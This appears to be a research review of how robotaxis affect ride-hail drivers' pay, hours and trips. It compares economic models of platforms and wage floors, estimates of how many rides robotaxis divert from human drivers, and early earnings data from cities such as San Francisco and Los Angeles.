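The published paper covers the gains and losses to riders and drivers together, to the platforms, and to society as a whole. It also compares robotaxis owned by platforms with robotaxis owned by individuals, who would offer their cars through the app when it suited them. The table shows the results from the abstract of *Ride-Hailing Platforms*. The cutoff between cheap and expensive can differ between columns.

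| Robotaxis | Riders and drivers together | Platforms | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, owned by platforms | Gain | Gain | Gains |
| Expensive, owned by platforms | Lose | Lose | Loses |
| Cheap, owned by individuals | Gain | Lose | Gains |
| Expensive, owned by individuals | Lose | Gain | Gains |

The first column doesn't show that the best case for riders and drivers combined is the worst for drivers. UCLA Anderson Review's summary says that drivers lose jobs and pay in all these cases, while riders generally benefit from cheaper and more available rides. When robotaxis are cheap, platforms use many of them, and lower fares help so many riders that their gains exceed drivers' losses. When robotaxis are expensive, drivers lose less, but their losses exceed riders' gains.

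The ownership results depend on when companies commit to the cars. Platforms that own robotaxis buy them in advance. If individuals own the cars, platforms can call on them as needed, and when the cars are cheap, either platform can easily start a price war. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has proposed such a service, in which owners would rent out their idle cars. Siddiq thought that partnerships between platforms and robotaxi companies were closer to platform ownership, because the partners decide how many cars to deploy before they know the demand.

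Noh, Tunca and Xu, in *Evolution of Ride Services*, modelled competition between a ride-hail platform and a robotaxi company with its own app, as in San Francisco. In their model, when a robotaxi company enters a market with a dominant ride-hail platform, the total number of vehicles may fall and riders may wait longer. If riders are impatient and the robotaxis are expensive to run, society can be worse off despite the added competition.

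Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) explains that a new robotaxi company charges low fares to attract riders, and the ride-hail platform has to match them. Low fares bring in more riders, who wait longer for a car. The platform can quickly change the number of drivers by taking a larger or smaller share of each fare, while the robotaxi company has to buy cars in advance and can lose a lot of money if it can't fill them.

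The most important result for drivers is that the total number of vehicles can fall. The robotaxi company adds cars, so the total can fall only if more drivers leave than robotaxis arrive. Castro and his colleagues reached the same conclusion for a single platform that favours its own robotaxis, but this can also happen when no platform steers trips away from drivers.

Tunca and Xu conclude that platforms with human drivers are likely to survive. This is less reassuring for drivers than for Uber's shareholders, because a platform that cuts drivers' pay to match a robotaxi's fare passes some of the loss on to them. Platforms can afford a price war partly because drivers own the cars and bear the cost of idle time. The conclusion also assumes that robotaxis don't yet have a large cost advantage, which is probably true for a company entering new cities but less clearly true for one adding cars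 in a city where it already operates, such as San Francisco.

### Which assumptions can be checked

The models differ in several ways at once, so it isn't always obvious which assumption causes a disagreement.

| Model | Companies | Who owns the robotaxis | How drivers respond | Result for drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian Gao | One platform | The platform | They leave until hourly pay recovers | Fewer drivers, at the same hourly pay |
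| Benjaafar and colleagues | One platform | The platform | More work when pay is higher, and they choose where to wait | Fewer drivers and lower pay, or more of both |
| Siddiq and Taylor | Two platforms | Platforms or individuals | More work when pay is higher | Fewer drivers and lower pay |
| Noh and colleagues | A platform and a robotaxi company | The robotaxi company | More work when the platform takes a smaller share | Drivers may leave faster than robotaxis arrive |

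Predictions of hourly pay depend most on the assumption about how readily drivers leave, which researchers can test by measuring pay and the number of drivers together. In the example at the start of this section, an elasticity of 4 means that losing 15% of trips cuts pay by about 3% and the number of drivers by about 12%. A 3% fall in pay is easy to miss among ordinary changes in fares, tips and seasons. A study of hourly earnings alone could therefore miss most of the effect, which matters when reading the early figures from American robotaxi cities. A legal wage floor would also change this pattern, because it can stop pay from falling.

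**One platform or several.** Models with one platform probably describe dispatching better than they describe pay. Most drivers use more than one app, according to Hall, which suggests that platforms have to compete for them. But *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, which tracks drivers' movements in New York, shows that they are available on two apps at once for less than 5% of their idle time. Drivers seem to switch between apps often but usually wait on one at a time. If so, a platform has some freedom in how it treats the drivers waiting on its app at a given moment, but could lose them over weeks if it pays less than its rival.

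**Who owns the cars** is usually public and varies by city. San Francisco resembles the model by Noh and colleagues. Uber's plan with Lucid and Nuro is closer to the models with one platform. None of the four models in the table quite fits Austin, where Uber assigns the trips but Waymo decides how many cars to supply. Once Waymo has its own app there in 2028, researchers could compare drivers' hours before and after the change.

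Finding out which cars a platform sends first is much harder, because the dispatch rules are private. Trip records by neighbourhood would provide indirect evidence. If a platform favours robotaxis as Castro and his colleagues predict, human drivers' share of trips should fall fastest downtown, and waits should grow most in the outskirts. New York publishes trip records by zone but has no robotaxi service to study.

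**The effect on drivers depends partly on whether demand grows.** The opening example assumes that every robotaxi trip replaces a human driver's trip. If 500 of the 1,500 robotaxi trips were new, drivers would lose only 1,000 trips, and 4,500 drivers could stay at $24 an hour instead of 4,250. Ride-hailing accounted for only 0.4% of trips by Americans in 2022, according to Hall, who expects that share to rise considerably if robotaxis make rides much cheaper. This growth would create work for drivers only if some of the new riders also used human-driven cars, for example when no robotaxi was nearby.

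## Does a minimum wage still protect drivers when a platform can use robotaxis?

A minimum wage can still protect drivers if it stays below the hourly cost of a robotaxi. In the one detailed model that tests this, the platform replaces most of its drivers with robotaxis once the minimum wage gets close to that cost. In a market with no robotaxis, a minimum wage can increase the number of drivers as well as their pay.

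### How a floor can create work

Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2019), in *Regulating TNCs*, modelled a single platform that sets fares and driver pay to maximise its profit. (TNC stands for transportation network company, the American legal term for a ride-hail platform. This is not the team that studied Lyft's guarantee.) In simplified notation:

cost of a trip to the rider = fare + *α* × wait

wait = *M* / √(number of idle cars)

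drivers' hourly pay = trips per hour × pay per trip / number of drivers

platform's profit = trips × (fare − pay per trip)

Here *α* is the value riders put on a minute of waiting, and *M* depends on the size of the city and the speed of traffic. With four times as many idle cars, riders wait half as long. People drive if the hourly pay is higher than their outside option.

The researchers fitted the model to Manhattan, with 5,089 cars on the road and 187 trips a minute. The average fare was $17, of which the driver received $10.20. That came to about $22.60 an hour before car costs.

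To attract one more driver, the platform has to raise everyone's pay by less than half a cent an hour. Across 5,089 drivers, that adds up to about $22.60 an hour, on top of the roughly $22.60 the new driver earns. The new driver therefore costs the platform about $45.20 an hour. The platform stops recruiting at this point, even though another driver would bring in far more than $22.60 an hour.

A minimum wage removes this reason to hire fewer drivers. If the law sets pay at $27.86 an hour, New York's original minimum, the platform has to pay every driver that much no matter how many it hires. One more driver then costs $27.86 an hour instead of $45.20, so the platform hires everyone willing to work at that rate.

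| | No floor | Floor of $27.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on the road | 5,089 | 6,276 |
| Trips per minute | 187 | 233 |
| Wait for pickup | 5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Cost to the rider, including the wait | $33.40 | $32.20 |
| Platform's profit per hour | $76,000 | $68,000 |

Riders gain because they wait less, although the fare rises by about 30 cents, judging from the other figures. If riders cared less about waiting, the platform might cut the fare instead.

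In this model, a minimum wage below $22.60 has no effect. Between $22.60 and $36.30, raising it brings more drivers and more trips. Above $36.30, the platform turns away people who want to drive, and fares and waiting times increase. At $39, the platform's profit is zero.

Li and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a pay floor slightly above the unregulated wage increases the number of drivers and trips in their model. How much higher the floor can go and still increase them depends on the inputs, especially how readily people start or stop driving. In the Manhattan example, a 23.3% rise in pay brings in 23.3% more drivers, which is an elasticity of labour supply of 1. Research on ride-hail taxes suggests that real drivers respond more strongly. With an elasticity of 4, one more driver would cost the platform about $28.25 an hour instead of $45.20. The platform would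 then have much less reason to hold pay down, so a floor could do less good.

Competition between platforms could also weaken the argument. The researchers wrote equations for two platforms competing for riders and drivers, but did not determine whether those equations have a stable solution.

### Limits on who can drive

The calculation above treats every hour as average. In the same model, unregulated pay is $25.10 an hour when there are 2,000 potential riders a minute and $17.80 when there are 1,000. A minimum wage that leads the platform to recruit more human drivers in the evening rush could therefore be too high for the early afternoon.

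According to Ghasemi and colleagues, Gurvich and co-authors argued that a minimum wage forces a platform to limit how many drivers can work at certain times, and that society can end up worse off. New York's lockouts fit this prediction.

Ghasemi and colleagues simulated lockouts in Amsterdam. Two platforms compete for 2,000 travellers and 200 potential drivers, who can each earn €12 an hour elsewhere. Each platform keeps 20% of fares, adjusts its fares over time and tops up the pay of any driver who earns less than the floor. In the runs with lockouts, platforms admit about one driver for every ten riders and favour the drivers who have worked most often. The table shows averages for the last 50 of 2,000 simulated days.

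| Hourly floor | Lockouts | Drivers | Hourly income | Riders | Wait (minutes) | Daily profit per platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 85 | €12.50 | 866 | 3.5 | €222 |
| €9.60 | No | 91 | €12.50 | 1,051 | 4.4 | €234 |
| €9.60 | Yes | 93 | €12.50 | 1,070 | 4.2 | €252 |
| €12.00 | No | 166 | €12.20 | 1,322 | 2.4 | −€620 |
| €12.00 | Yes | 65 | €14.20 | 630 | 3.9 | −€29 |
| €14.40 | No | 175 | €14.20 | 819 | 2.0 | −€2,400 |
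| €14.40 | Yes | 65 | €15.30 | 630 | 3.9 | −€172 |

In the simulation, a €12 pay floor almost doubles the number of drivers if platforms don't lock any out, although average income falls slightly. More drivers stay because the guarantee protects them from bad days. But the platforms lose money, which gives them a strong reason to lock drivers out. When they do, there are 24% fewer drivers than with no floor, and those who remain earn 14% more. Drivers' combined earnings are about €920 an hour, compared with €1,060 with no floor. The simulation assumes that anyone locked out can earn €12 an hour elsewhere, which may not be true of real drivers.

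The figure of 65 drivers follows largely from the ten-to-one rule, which the researchers chose. A platform that chose the most profitable number might admit more or fewer. The platforms' losses also depend on the fixed 20% fee. The Manhattan platform keeps 40% of each fare, so it can fund a higher pay floor from its profit. Zhang and Nie, also summarised by Ghasemi and colleagues, reached a more favourable conclusion about competing platforms. In their model, a minimum wage limits price wars and benefits drivers, riders and platforms.

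### What changes when the platform can buy robotaxis

Li and colleagues briefly considered robotaxis. A driver with a car costs about $55,000 a year at $27.86 an hour for 2,000 hours, and they concluded that a robotaxi would have to cost less than that per year to be as profitable. This looked unlikely in 2019, when one company was charging cities $14,000 a month, or $168,000 a year, for each self-driving vehicle.

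However, a robotaxi can work far more than 2,000 hours a year. The blog Live in the Future estimates that one of Waymo's older Jaguars costs $65,400 a year. At that cost, the car would match the $27.86 hourly floor if it worked 2,350 hours a year, or about six and a half hours a day. Even allowing for the company costs that this estimate leaves out, a pay floor at New York's 2019 level may no longer rule out replacing drivers.

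A platform can also add a robotaxi without raising the cost of the others, whereas to recruit another driver it has to raise every driver's pay. It may therefore buy robotaxis even when each costs more per hour than a driver earns.

Ao, Lai and Li (2021), in *Ride-Sourcing Platforms with Mixed Autonomy*, modelled this choice for San Francisco, which they divided into 19 zones. The platform sets a fare for each zone, decides how many robotaxis to use and where they should wait, and sets drivers' average hourly pay. Its aim is to maximise:

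profit = fares − *C* × (number of robotaxis) − *q* × (number of drivers)

*C* is the hourly cost of a robotaxi, and *q* is drivers' hourly pay before car costs. More people drive when *q* is higher. Drivers choose where to wait. 5% of riders will accept only a human driver, and everyone else gets the nearest available car.

Sending robotaxis before human drivers may not affect a platform's profit much. Wei, Pedarsani and Coogan (2019) found in *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks* that a platform free to set fares and pay can make the same maximum profit whether it sends robotaxis first, sends drivers first or treats them equally.

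In Ao and colleagues' model, about 3,840 people drive when there are no robotaxis, and they earn $26.55 an hour. The researchers then lowered the cost of a robotaxi from $60 to $5 an hour. The platform starts buying robotaxis at about $42.50 an hour, which is 60% more than a driver earns. Much of that gap is due to the cost of recruiting, because the model's supply formula implies that one more driver would cost the platform about $36 an hour. The rest is probably because the platform can send robotaxis wherever they are needed.

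Robotaxis start in the city centre and reach the last zone, on the outskirts, when the cost falls to $25.50. As they spread, drivers' pay falls and many move to the suburbs, where they wait longer between trips. Most riders wait less than before, but those in the suburbs generally wait longer than those in the centre. The Theil index, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same access, roughly doubles from 0.017 to 0.033. Some drivers remain at every cost the researchers tested, partly because some riders insist on a human driver.

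### Where the minimum wage stops helping

Ao and colleagues tested a wage floor with the cost of a robotaxi fixed at $26 an hour. As the floor rises from $21 to $24.80, the platform hires more drivers and uses fewer robotaxis, for the same reason as in Manhattan. This hardly affects riders, because the extra drivers mostly replace robotaxis.

Once the minimum wage reaches $24.80, the effect reverses, and the platform quickly replaces most of its drivers with robotaxis. The paper's conclusion describes this as complete replacement, but its detailed results show slightly less than that.

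Even the best floor in this range helps drivers a lot but only partly restores what they had before robotaxis. It pays $24.80 an hour instead of $26.55. Under the model's supply formula, about 3,160 people would drive at that rate, compared with 3,840 originally and about 1,950 at $21.

The switching point is just below the cost of a robotaxi. This makes sense because, once the pay floor binds, each driver costs the platform exactly the floor, and the platform has little reason to pay a driver more than it would pay for a robotaxi, which it can also control. If robotaxis cost $18 an hour instead of $26, the switching point would presumably fall to about $17, but the researchers tested the floor with only one robotaxi cost.

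The algorithm finds an approximate solution, with a profit up to 5.2% below its upper bound, so the true switching point may differ a little from $24.80. A bigger problem is the average fare of $44.07, far above the $15 to $20 that Obi found in the San Francisco area. At that fare, drivers receive only about a fifth of what riders pay. The switching point shouldn't depend much on the fare, since it comes from comparing two kinds of car, but the finding that riders are barely affected may be less reliable.

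Ao and colleagues also tested a ban on robotaxi pickups in the city centre, though robotaxis could still drop passengers off there. The ban resembles New York's rule for green taxis, which can't pick up street hails in the busiest part of Manhattan. The platform then needs drivers for every trip that starts in the centre, so many keep their jobs even when robotaxis are very cheap. A wage floor can't offer that protection, because the range of wage floors that are safe for drivers shrinks as robotaxi costs fall.

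Riders in the suburbs benefit from the ban because the platform sends its robotaxis there. Riders in the centre who are willing to take a robotaxi can be worse off, and the platform makes less money. Robotaxis also have to drive out of the centre without passengers after each drop-off there, although the ban still reduces the total number of cars in the centre.

### When higher pay drives drivers away

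A driver's income depends on both the rate of pay and how often the platform sends trips. *Getting Out of Your Own Way* (Castro and Frazelle, 2024) found that a pay rise can therefore lead fewer people to choose to drive. Higher wages make robotaxis more attractive to the platform, so it buys more of them and drivers get fewer trips.

For example, a driver who earns $30 an hour while busy, and is busy 70% of the time, makes $21 per online hour. If the platform raises the rate to $33 but buys enough robotaxis to cut the driver's busy time to 60%, the driver makes $19.80 per online hour.

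Castro and Frazelle also considered a platform that can buy more robotaxis after seeing how many people have signed up to drive. This flexibility can reduce the platform's profit by more than 38% in some cases. This is probably because drivers expect the platform to buy more cars and take trips from them, so it has to offer higher pay to attract them. Higher pay in turn gives it more reason to buy robotaxis. The platform might earn more if it could convince drivers that it would stop buying them.

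Uber (2026) says it has partnerships with more than 25 leading developers of self-driving vehicles, so it may find such a promise hard to make. But a partner that owns the cars also helps decide how many to supply, which limits Uber's flexibility.

The platform sets pay in Castro and Frazelle's model, so it isn't a direct test of a legal minimum. But pay floors that cover only engaged time, such as those in Massachusetts and California, would do little to prevent this loss of trips. Ao and colleagues' floor applies to average earnings over all working time, so extra waiting can't push pay below it, but the platform can still respond by letting fewer people work.

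### Two situations with different limits

These studies are about a platform that can choose between drivers and robotaxis. In San Francisco, Waymo sells rides through its own app, so Uber can't replace a driver with a Waymo there, and a wage floor works differently.

The example below uses invented figures. For every extra dollar of hourly pay, another 100 people will drive, so 2,000 people will drive for $20 an hour. The first car on the road would bring in $60 an hour, and every 100 cars reduce what the next one brings in by $1. The platform sets pay to maximise its profit.

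In the third column, the platform can also buy robotaxis, which do the same work as drivers and cost $26 an hour. In the fourth, an outside operator has taken enough riders that the platform's first car would bring in only $45.

| Hourly wage floor | Drivers, no robotaxis | Drivers, platform can buy robotaxis | Drivers, outside operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 (paid $20) | 1,300 (paid $13) | 1,500 (paid $15) |
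| $20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| $25 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| $27 | 2,700 | 0 | 1,800 |
| $30 | 3,000 | 0 | 1,500 |

When the platform can buy robotaxis, their cost limits how high a pay floor can go and still protect drivers. With no floor, the platform buys 2,100 robotaxis and cuts drivers' pay to $13. A $25 floor brings back all the lost drivers and adds more, but a $27 floor leaves none. A regulator who doesn't know what robotaxis cost could easily set the floor too high, and a floor that is safe this year could become too high as robotaxi costs fall.

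In the earlier comparison, California's wage floor was close to the break-even wage and New York's was far above it. If a platform could buy as many robotaxis as it wanted at the cost used in that comparison, the model predicts that it would replace drivers at New York's floor.

The platform would probably keep some drivers for the busiest hours, when an extra robotaxi can cost more than a driver, even at New York's minimum pay. Ao and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because it has no rush hour.

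**When an outside operator owns the robotaxis,** how high the wage floor can go depends on what riders will pay for a human driver. The operator saves nothing by replacing one of Uber's drivers, and Uber has no robotaxis to switch to. A moderate floor may help Uber compete by attracting more drivers and shortening waits. In the example, a $20 floor increases the number of drivers from 1,500 to 2,000. Above $22.50, the platform can't profitably use everyone who wants to drive, so it turns some people away. The number of drivers then declines gradually, falling below its unregulated level only when the floor exceeds $30.

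This still protects drivers less than a floor does before the operator arrives. Without robotaxis, all 2,500 people willing to drive for $25 could work, but competition from the operator reduces that to 2,000. The real loss could be larger, because the example holds the operator's fares and number of cars fixed. If a high floor pushed up Uber's fares, Waymo would have a good reason to expand. If its cars were already cheaper than drivers, it could expand even with a lower floor.

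The evidence for this second situation is much weaker. Li and colleagues and Ghasemi and colleagues studied wage floors without an outside robotaxi operator. *Ride-Hailing Platforms* mainly examines who gains from robotaxis, not the effect of a wage floor. Models that combine a wage floor, a ride-hail platform and a rival robotaxi company are hard to find, although San Francisco has all three.

Austin and Atlanta don't fit either situation exactly. A higher minimum wage for drivers could lead Uber to send more trips to Waymo's cars there, but only Waymo can add cars. From 2028, Uber could face both situations at once, with Waymo as a rival and other companies' robotaxis on its own platform.

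## Do robotaxis take rides from human drivers or add new ones?

If each of 100 robotaxi rides replaces a trip with a human driver, drivers lose 100 trips. If people would otherwise have made all 100 journeys by bus, in their own cars or not at all, drivers lose none. The diversion rate is the share of robotaxi rides that replace human-driven ride-hail trips:

diversion rate = (human-driven trips without robotaxis − human-driven trips with them) / robotaxi rides

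The diversion rate can be negative if trying a robotaxi leads people to use ride-hailing more in general. Hubbard puts Waymo's California rides at about 51,000 a day in September 2026, so each 10 percentage points of diversion would take about 5,100 trips a day from human drivers. At the 15 to 17 trips a day that California drivers averaged in the year to August 2020, 5,100 trips are the work of about 320 drivers.

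### How to estimate diversion

Researchers have to estimate how many trips human drivers would have made in San Francisco if Waymo had never arrived, using data from similar places or people.

In a hypothetical city, drivers make 100,000 trips a week before robotaxis arrive. A year later they make 98,000, and robotaxis provide another 12,000. Compared with the year before, drivers have lost 2,000 trips, a diversion rate of 17%. But if human-driven trips grew by 4% in similar cities without robotaxis, drivers in this city would probably have made 104,000. By that estimate they have lost 6,000 trips, a diversion rate of 50%. A platform could still truthfully report that total trips, including robotaxi rides, grew by 10%.

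The diversion rate also determines how much work drivers lose at a given robotaxi market share. If robotaxis provide 15% of a city's trips, a diversion rate of 100% leaves drivers with 15% less work than they would have had without robotaxis. The loss is 8% at a diversion rate of 50%, and 4% at 25%.

### Market shares and what they measure

The data firm YipitData put Waymo's share of ride-hailing in San Francisco at 27% in 2025 and 15% in 2026, but the two figures probably cover different areas, so they may not show a real drop. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US*, an AFP report from June 2025, gives the 27% figure and places Waymo ahead of Lyft and behind Uber, which had more than 50%. Underscore SF's *In San Francisco, Waymo Has Now Bested Lyft. Uber Is Next* describes the data as gross bookings up to April 2025. According to New Market Pitch's *How's Waymo doing these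 days?*, YipitData counted only rides inside Waymo's San Francisco operating zone. That site is a weak source, but the detail is plausible.

The later estimates, for June 2026, come from a Business Insider report, which Darth Sahara (2026) summarised for a Russian news site in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. According to the summary, the measured area changed as Waymo expanded. By September 2026, Waymo served more than 330 square miles around San Francisco, about seven times the area of the city.

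Expanding into a new area can lower Waymo's share of bookings even as its total bookings grow. Suppose it has 27% of $100 million in bookings in the city, then expands into suburbs where it gets 5% of another $120 million. Its bookings rise from $27 million to $33 million, but its share across the city and suburbs is 15%.

Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) used credit card data instead. It found that Waymo's share of San Francisco's ride-hail spending rose from about 1% two years after its 2021 launch there to over 14% in early January 2025.

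| Date | Waymo's share | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | over 14% | Card spending on ride-hailing in San Francisco | Earnest Analytics |
| Spring 2025 | 27% | Bookings, probably within Waymo's San Francisco zone | The Star |
| June 2026 | 15% | Bookings in San Francisco, probably over a larger area | Darth Sahara |
| June 2026 | 15% | Bookings in Los Angeles | Darth Sahara |
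| June 2026 | 16% | Bookings in Phoenix | Darth Sahara |

In the months before June 2026, Waymo's share of bookings reached 16% in San Francisco, 17% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. Its share of trips is probably a little lower, at least in San Francisco, because its rides there cost more. At the average fares in Obi's winter study, 15% of bookings would be about 13% of trips.

Other published market shares leave out human drivers. Apptopia's *Waymo's Robotaxi Lead Is Shrinking* reports that Zoox's share of monthly users across three robotaxi apps rose from 15% to a quarter in the first half of 2026.

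Even a consistent market share can't show how many trips drivers lost. Between the end of 2023 and January 2025, Uber's share of San Francisco ride-hail spending fell from 63% to just under 55%, and Lyft's from 35% to 31%. Earnest Analytics concludes that Waymo took share mostly from Uber. But the shares would have changed in the same way if Uber and Lyft had kept all their revenue and Waymo's growth had all been new spending. For every $100 that riders spent before, they would now spend about $114.50, with $63 (55%) going to Uber, $35 (31%) to Lyft and $16.50 (14%) to Waymo. The shares would also be the same if total spending had stayed flat and Waymo had taken all its new revenue from the other two.

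### Riders who started using Waymo

A better approach is to follow individual riders. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) did this with emailed receipts from Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It compared Uber users who took their first ride through Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 to Uber users in the same places who never rode in a Waymo. The table shows average rides per person over six months. The Uber figures for people who never used Waymo, and for both groups in 2026, are calculated from the percentages YipitData published.

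| | Started using Waymo | Never used Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 268 | 9,493 |
| Uber trips, January–June 2025 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Uber trips, January–June 2026 | 16.0 | 9.4 |
| All rides, January–June 2025 | 22.8 | 12.9 |
| All rides, January–June 2026 | 25.3 | 11.4 |

People who adopted Waymo cut their Uber trips by 13.8%, about as much as people who didn't (13.2%). If Waymo had been replacing Uber trips, the adopters' Uber use should have fallen noticeably faster. Their total rides rose by 11%, while the other group's fell by about 12%. This suggests that they would not otherwise have used ride-hailing for most of their Waymo trips.

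The diversion rate also depends on how much adopters' use of Lyft changed. Lyft accounted for the other 4.2 rides they took in early 2025, but YipitData doesn't report the figure for a year later. If their use of Lyft changed as little as the other group's, they took about 5.3 Waymo rides each, and almost none of those replaced a human-driven trip. If they halved their Lyft rides, the diversion rate was close to 30%, and if they gave up Lyft, it was about 45%.

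The sample of 268 people is also small. People's ride-hailing varies a lot from year to year. If the standard deviation of the change were 15 Uber trips (an illustrative figure), the margin of error for the average change would be about 1.8 trips per person. That is a third of the Waymo rides they may have taken, so the study could miss a substantial loss of Uber trips.

People also chose whether to try Waymo. Someone who sells their car or starts a job across town needs more rides, so they may try a new app. Without Waymo, they would have taken those extra trips with Uber, so Uber use can stay stable even when Waymo is taking trips from it. The adopters also took 72% more Uber trips than the others at the start. People who start using Waymo later may be more likely to substitute it for Uber.

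Data from Earnest Analytics show that Uber users spent less on Uber after trying Waymo, but do not establish that Waymo caused the drop. These users spent an average of $189 on Uber in the quarter before their first Waymo purchase and $174 four quarters after it. There was no comparison group, and YipitData's panel shows that Uber use can fall just as fast among people who never try Waymo. The same Earnest users had spent about $176 a year before the $189 quarter, so the $189 may have been unusually high and the drop a return to roughly their earlier level.

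Waymo's fares suggest that more than a few of its rides would otherwise have gone to human drivers. Waymo charged more than Uber and Lyft in both of Obi's Bay Area studies, so it wasn't attracting new customers with lower fares. Most people who will pay $20 for a Waymo would presumably have paid $17 for an Uber, unless they particularly wanted a car without a driver.

### Near-random assignment in China

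*Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, reduces the problem of self-selection. It studies a large Chinese ride-hail platform that added robotaxis in one city district in May 2022, at about the same price as its standard rides. Riders could request a human driver, a robotaxi or either. When a rider accepted either, the platform chose the car to suit its dispatching, regardless of who the rider was.

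The researchers compared 5,813 people who got a robotaxi at least once with 9,407 who requested one but always got a driver. Using difference-in-differences over the four months before and after the launch, they found that a robotaxi ride led people to take 23.2% more rides on the platform. What the study calls "regular rides" also rose by 10.2%.

The second figure covers only requests that didn't include the robotaxi option. It leaves out trips by people who accepted either and got a human driver, so it doesn't measure growth in all human-driven trips. The published averages imply that people in the robotaxi group took about 0.21 rides a week from requests that did include the option. Even if robotaxis had served all those rides, human-driven trips on the platform would have fallen by only about 0.04 per person per week, so the diversion rate is at most about 20%.

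Assignment was close to random for each request, but people who made more requests were more likely to get a robotaxi at least once, so the robotaxi group may include more people whose need for rides was growing anyway. Two checks make this less worrying. Regular rides in that group didn't increase before the first robotaxi trip. The researchers also matched 4,433 people with similar riders who requested a robotaxi in the same week but got a driver, and the increase was larger than in the main comparison.

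The growth in regular rides is less certain than the growth in total rides. When Shen and colleagues instead used people who had never requested a robotaxi as the comparison group, total rides still rose, but the increase in regular rides almost disappeared and was no longer statistically significant.

A ride that is new to one platform may have moved from another. Some people in the study ordered cars through both the platform's own app and Gaode, a Chinese map app that sends requests to many platforms. Their rides rose most inside the robotaxi district and fell outside it, probably because they switched between companies depending on where robotaxis were available. So some drivers on rival platforms probably lost trips that the study doesn't count.

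People who seemed to use only the one platform also took more rides, and on more days of the week, which is better evidence that total ridership grew. But the researchers couldn't see rides on every competing app. The district also had few robotaxis, and a much larger fleet could affect riders' habits differently.

### Buses, walking and private cars

A robotaxi ride that doesn't replace a ride-hail trip either replaces another way of travelling or is a journey that the passenger wouldn't otherwise have made. Waymo wants its cars to be an alternative to car ownership, its policy manager Anthony Perez said at a conference covered by Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Means Way Mo’ Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026). According to the article, Uber and Lyft once made the same promise, but their arrival increased total driving in New York and didn't reduce car ownership.

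Research on human-driven ride-hailing gives some idea of which robotaxi trips might replace public transport trips. *Substitution or Complement?* (2025) found that rides were much more likely to substitute for public transport where the average trip took 30 minutes than where it took 18. Because the study classified rides using walking distances and differences in travel time, it shows where public transport was a practical alternative, but not whether riders would have used it.

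Some robotaxi rides may instead help people reach a train. Rudick (2026), in *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program*, reports that transit advocates thought Waymo's credit for public transport users could do some good for regional rail but stressed that it was no substitute for good bus service. There is even less evidence on walking.

Surveys about robotaxis can be very unreliable, which makes it hard to learn from riders how they would otherwise have travelled. In June 2026, Schackart, Brenczewski and Whitney (2026) reported in *The Mobility Stack* that 54% of 405 ride-hail users claimed to have taken a driverless ride, a share the analysts thought was too high. Almost half of those people said they had used Tesla's service, which then ran in only a few Texas markets, and 16% named Baidu's, which operates mainly in China. If people can't reliably report whether their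 car had a driver, their guesses about what they would have done without it are weak evidence.

### The companies' case for a growing market

Uber says that robotaxis enlarge the whole market. In investor documents quoted by Streetsblog NYC, it lists Austin and Atlanta among its fastest-growing areas in the US and says that robotaxis expanded ride-hailing overall in San Francisco. In May 2026 its chief executive said that Waymo's rollout was "not impacting" Uber's business (Jain, 2026, *Uber CEO Says Waymo Rollout ‘Not Impacting’ Business*).

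Uber has a strong interest in investors and regulators believing this. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives discussed $10 billion of planned investment in self-driving vehicles and commitments for about 120,000 cars. Lyft, which earns fees from Waymo's fleet in Nashville, has a similar interest, but figures from Lyft on how many rides robotaxis take from human drivers are hard to find.

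Even if Uber's growth figures are right, they don't show that drivers lost nothing, because the market might have grown without robotaxis. On the same call, Uber reported that trips in Los Angeles and San Francisco had grown considerably faster than in the rest of the country. Its chief financial officer gave another reason for this, which was that Uber was using its insurance savings to attract business, particularly in California. The World Cup also increased demand that quarter, and both areas hosted matches. Companywide, bookings for rides rose by 18% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, but this figure is even less useful because most of those rides were in places without robotaxis.

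In Austin and Atlanta, human drivers can gain only if the robotaxis bring in enough extra requests to make up for the trips Uber gives to Waymo. Uber reports that human-driven trips have grown in both cities, but a proper test would compare that growth with growth in similar cities where Uber offers no robotaxis.

More Uber trips don't guarantee more work for each driver, either. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites data from Gridwise, which makes an app for gig workers, showing that ride-hail drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. This could happen even as Uber's trips increase, if Lyft is losing trips or more people are sharing the work.

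## What has happened to drivers' pay and hours in American robotaxi cities?

Between July 2024 and July 2025, ride-hail drivers' hourly pay fell in San Francisco, Austin, Los Angeles and Phoenix but rose slightly nationwide. By the spring of 2026, drivers in San Francisco were earning more per quarter than two years earlier. Nearly all of these figures come from Gridwise, which says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the same cities.

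### Hourly pay from 2024 to 2025

The table uses Gridwise's figures as given in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Utilization is the share of drivers' time spent with a passenger aboard. The third column subtracts the national change in pay from each city's, the simplest form of difference-in-differences. For San Francisco, -6.9 minus 1.0 gives -7.9 points. The last column is calculated from the pay and utilization figures.

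| City | Hourly pay | Difference from national change (points) | Utilization | Implied pay per hour with a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | -6.9% | -7.9 | -3.1% | -3.9% |
| Austin | -5.3% | -6.3 | +1.3% | -6.5% |
| Los Angeles | -4.7% | -5.7 | -8.6% | +4.3% |
| Phoenix | -3.8% | -4.8 | +1.4% | -5.1% |
| Nationwide | +1.0% | | -2.9% | +4.0% |

In Los Angeles, drivers' pay per hour with a passenger rose about as much as it did nationally. Drivers there earned less because they spent a smaller share of their time with passengers. That share would fall if Waymo took some of their trips, but also if more people started driving for ride-hail companies.

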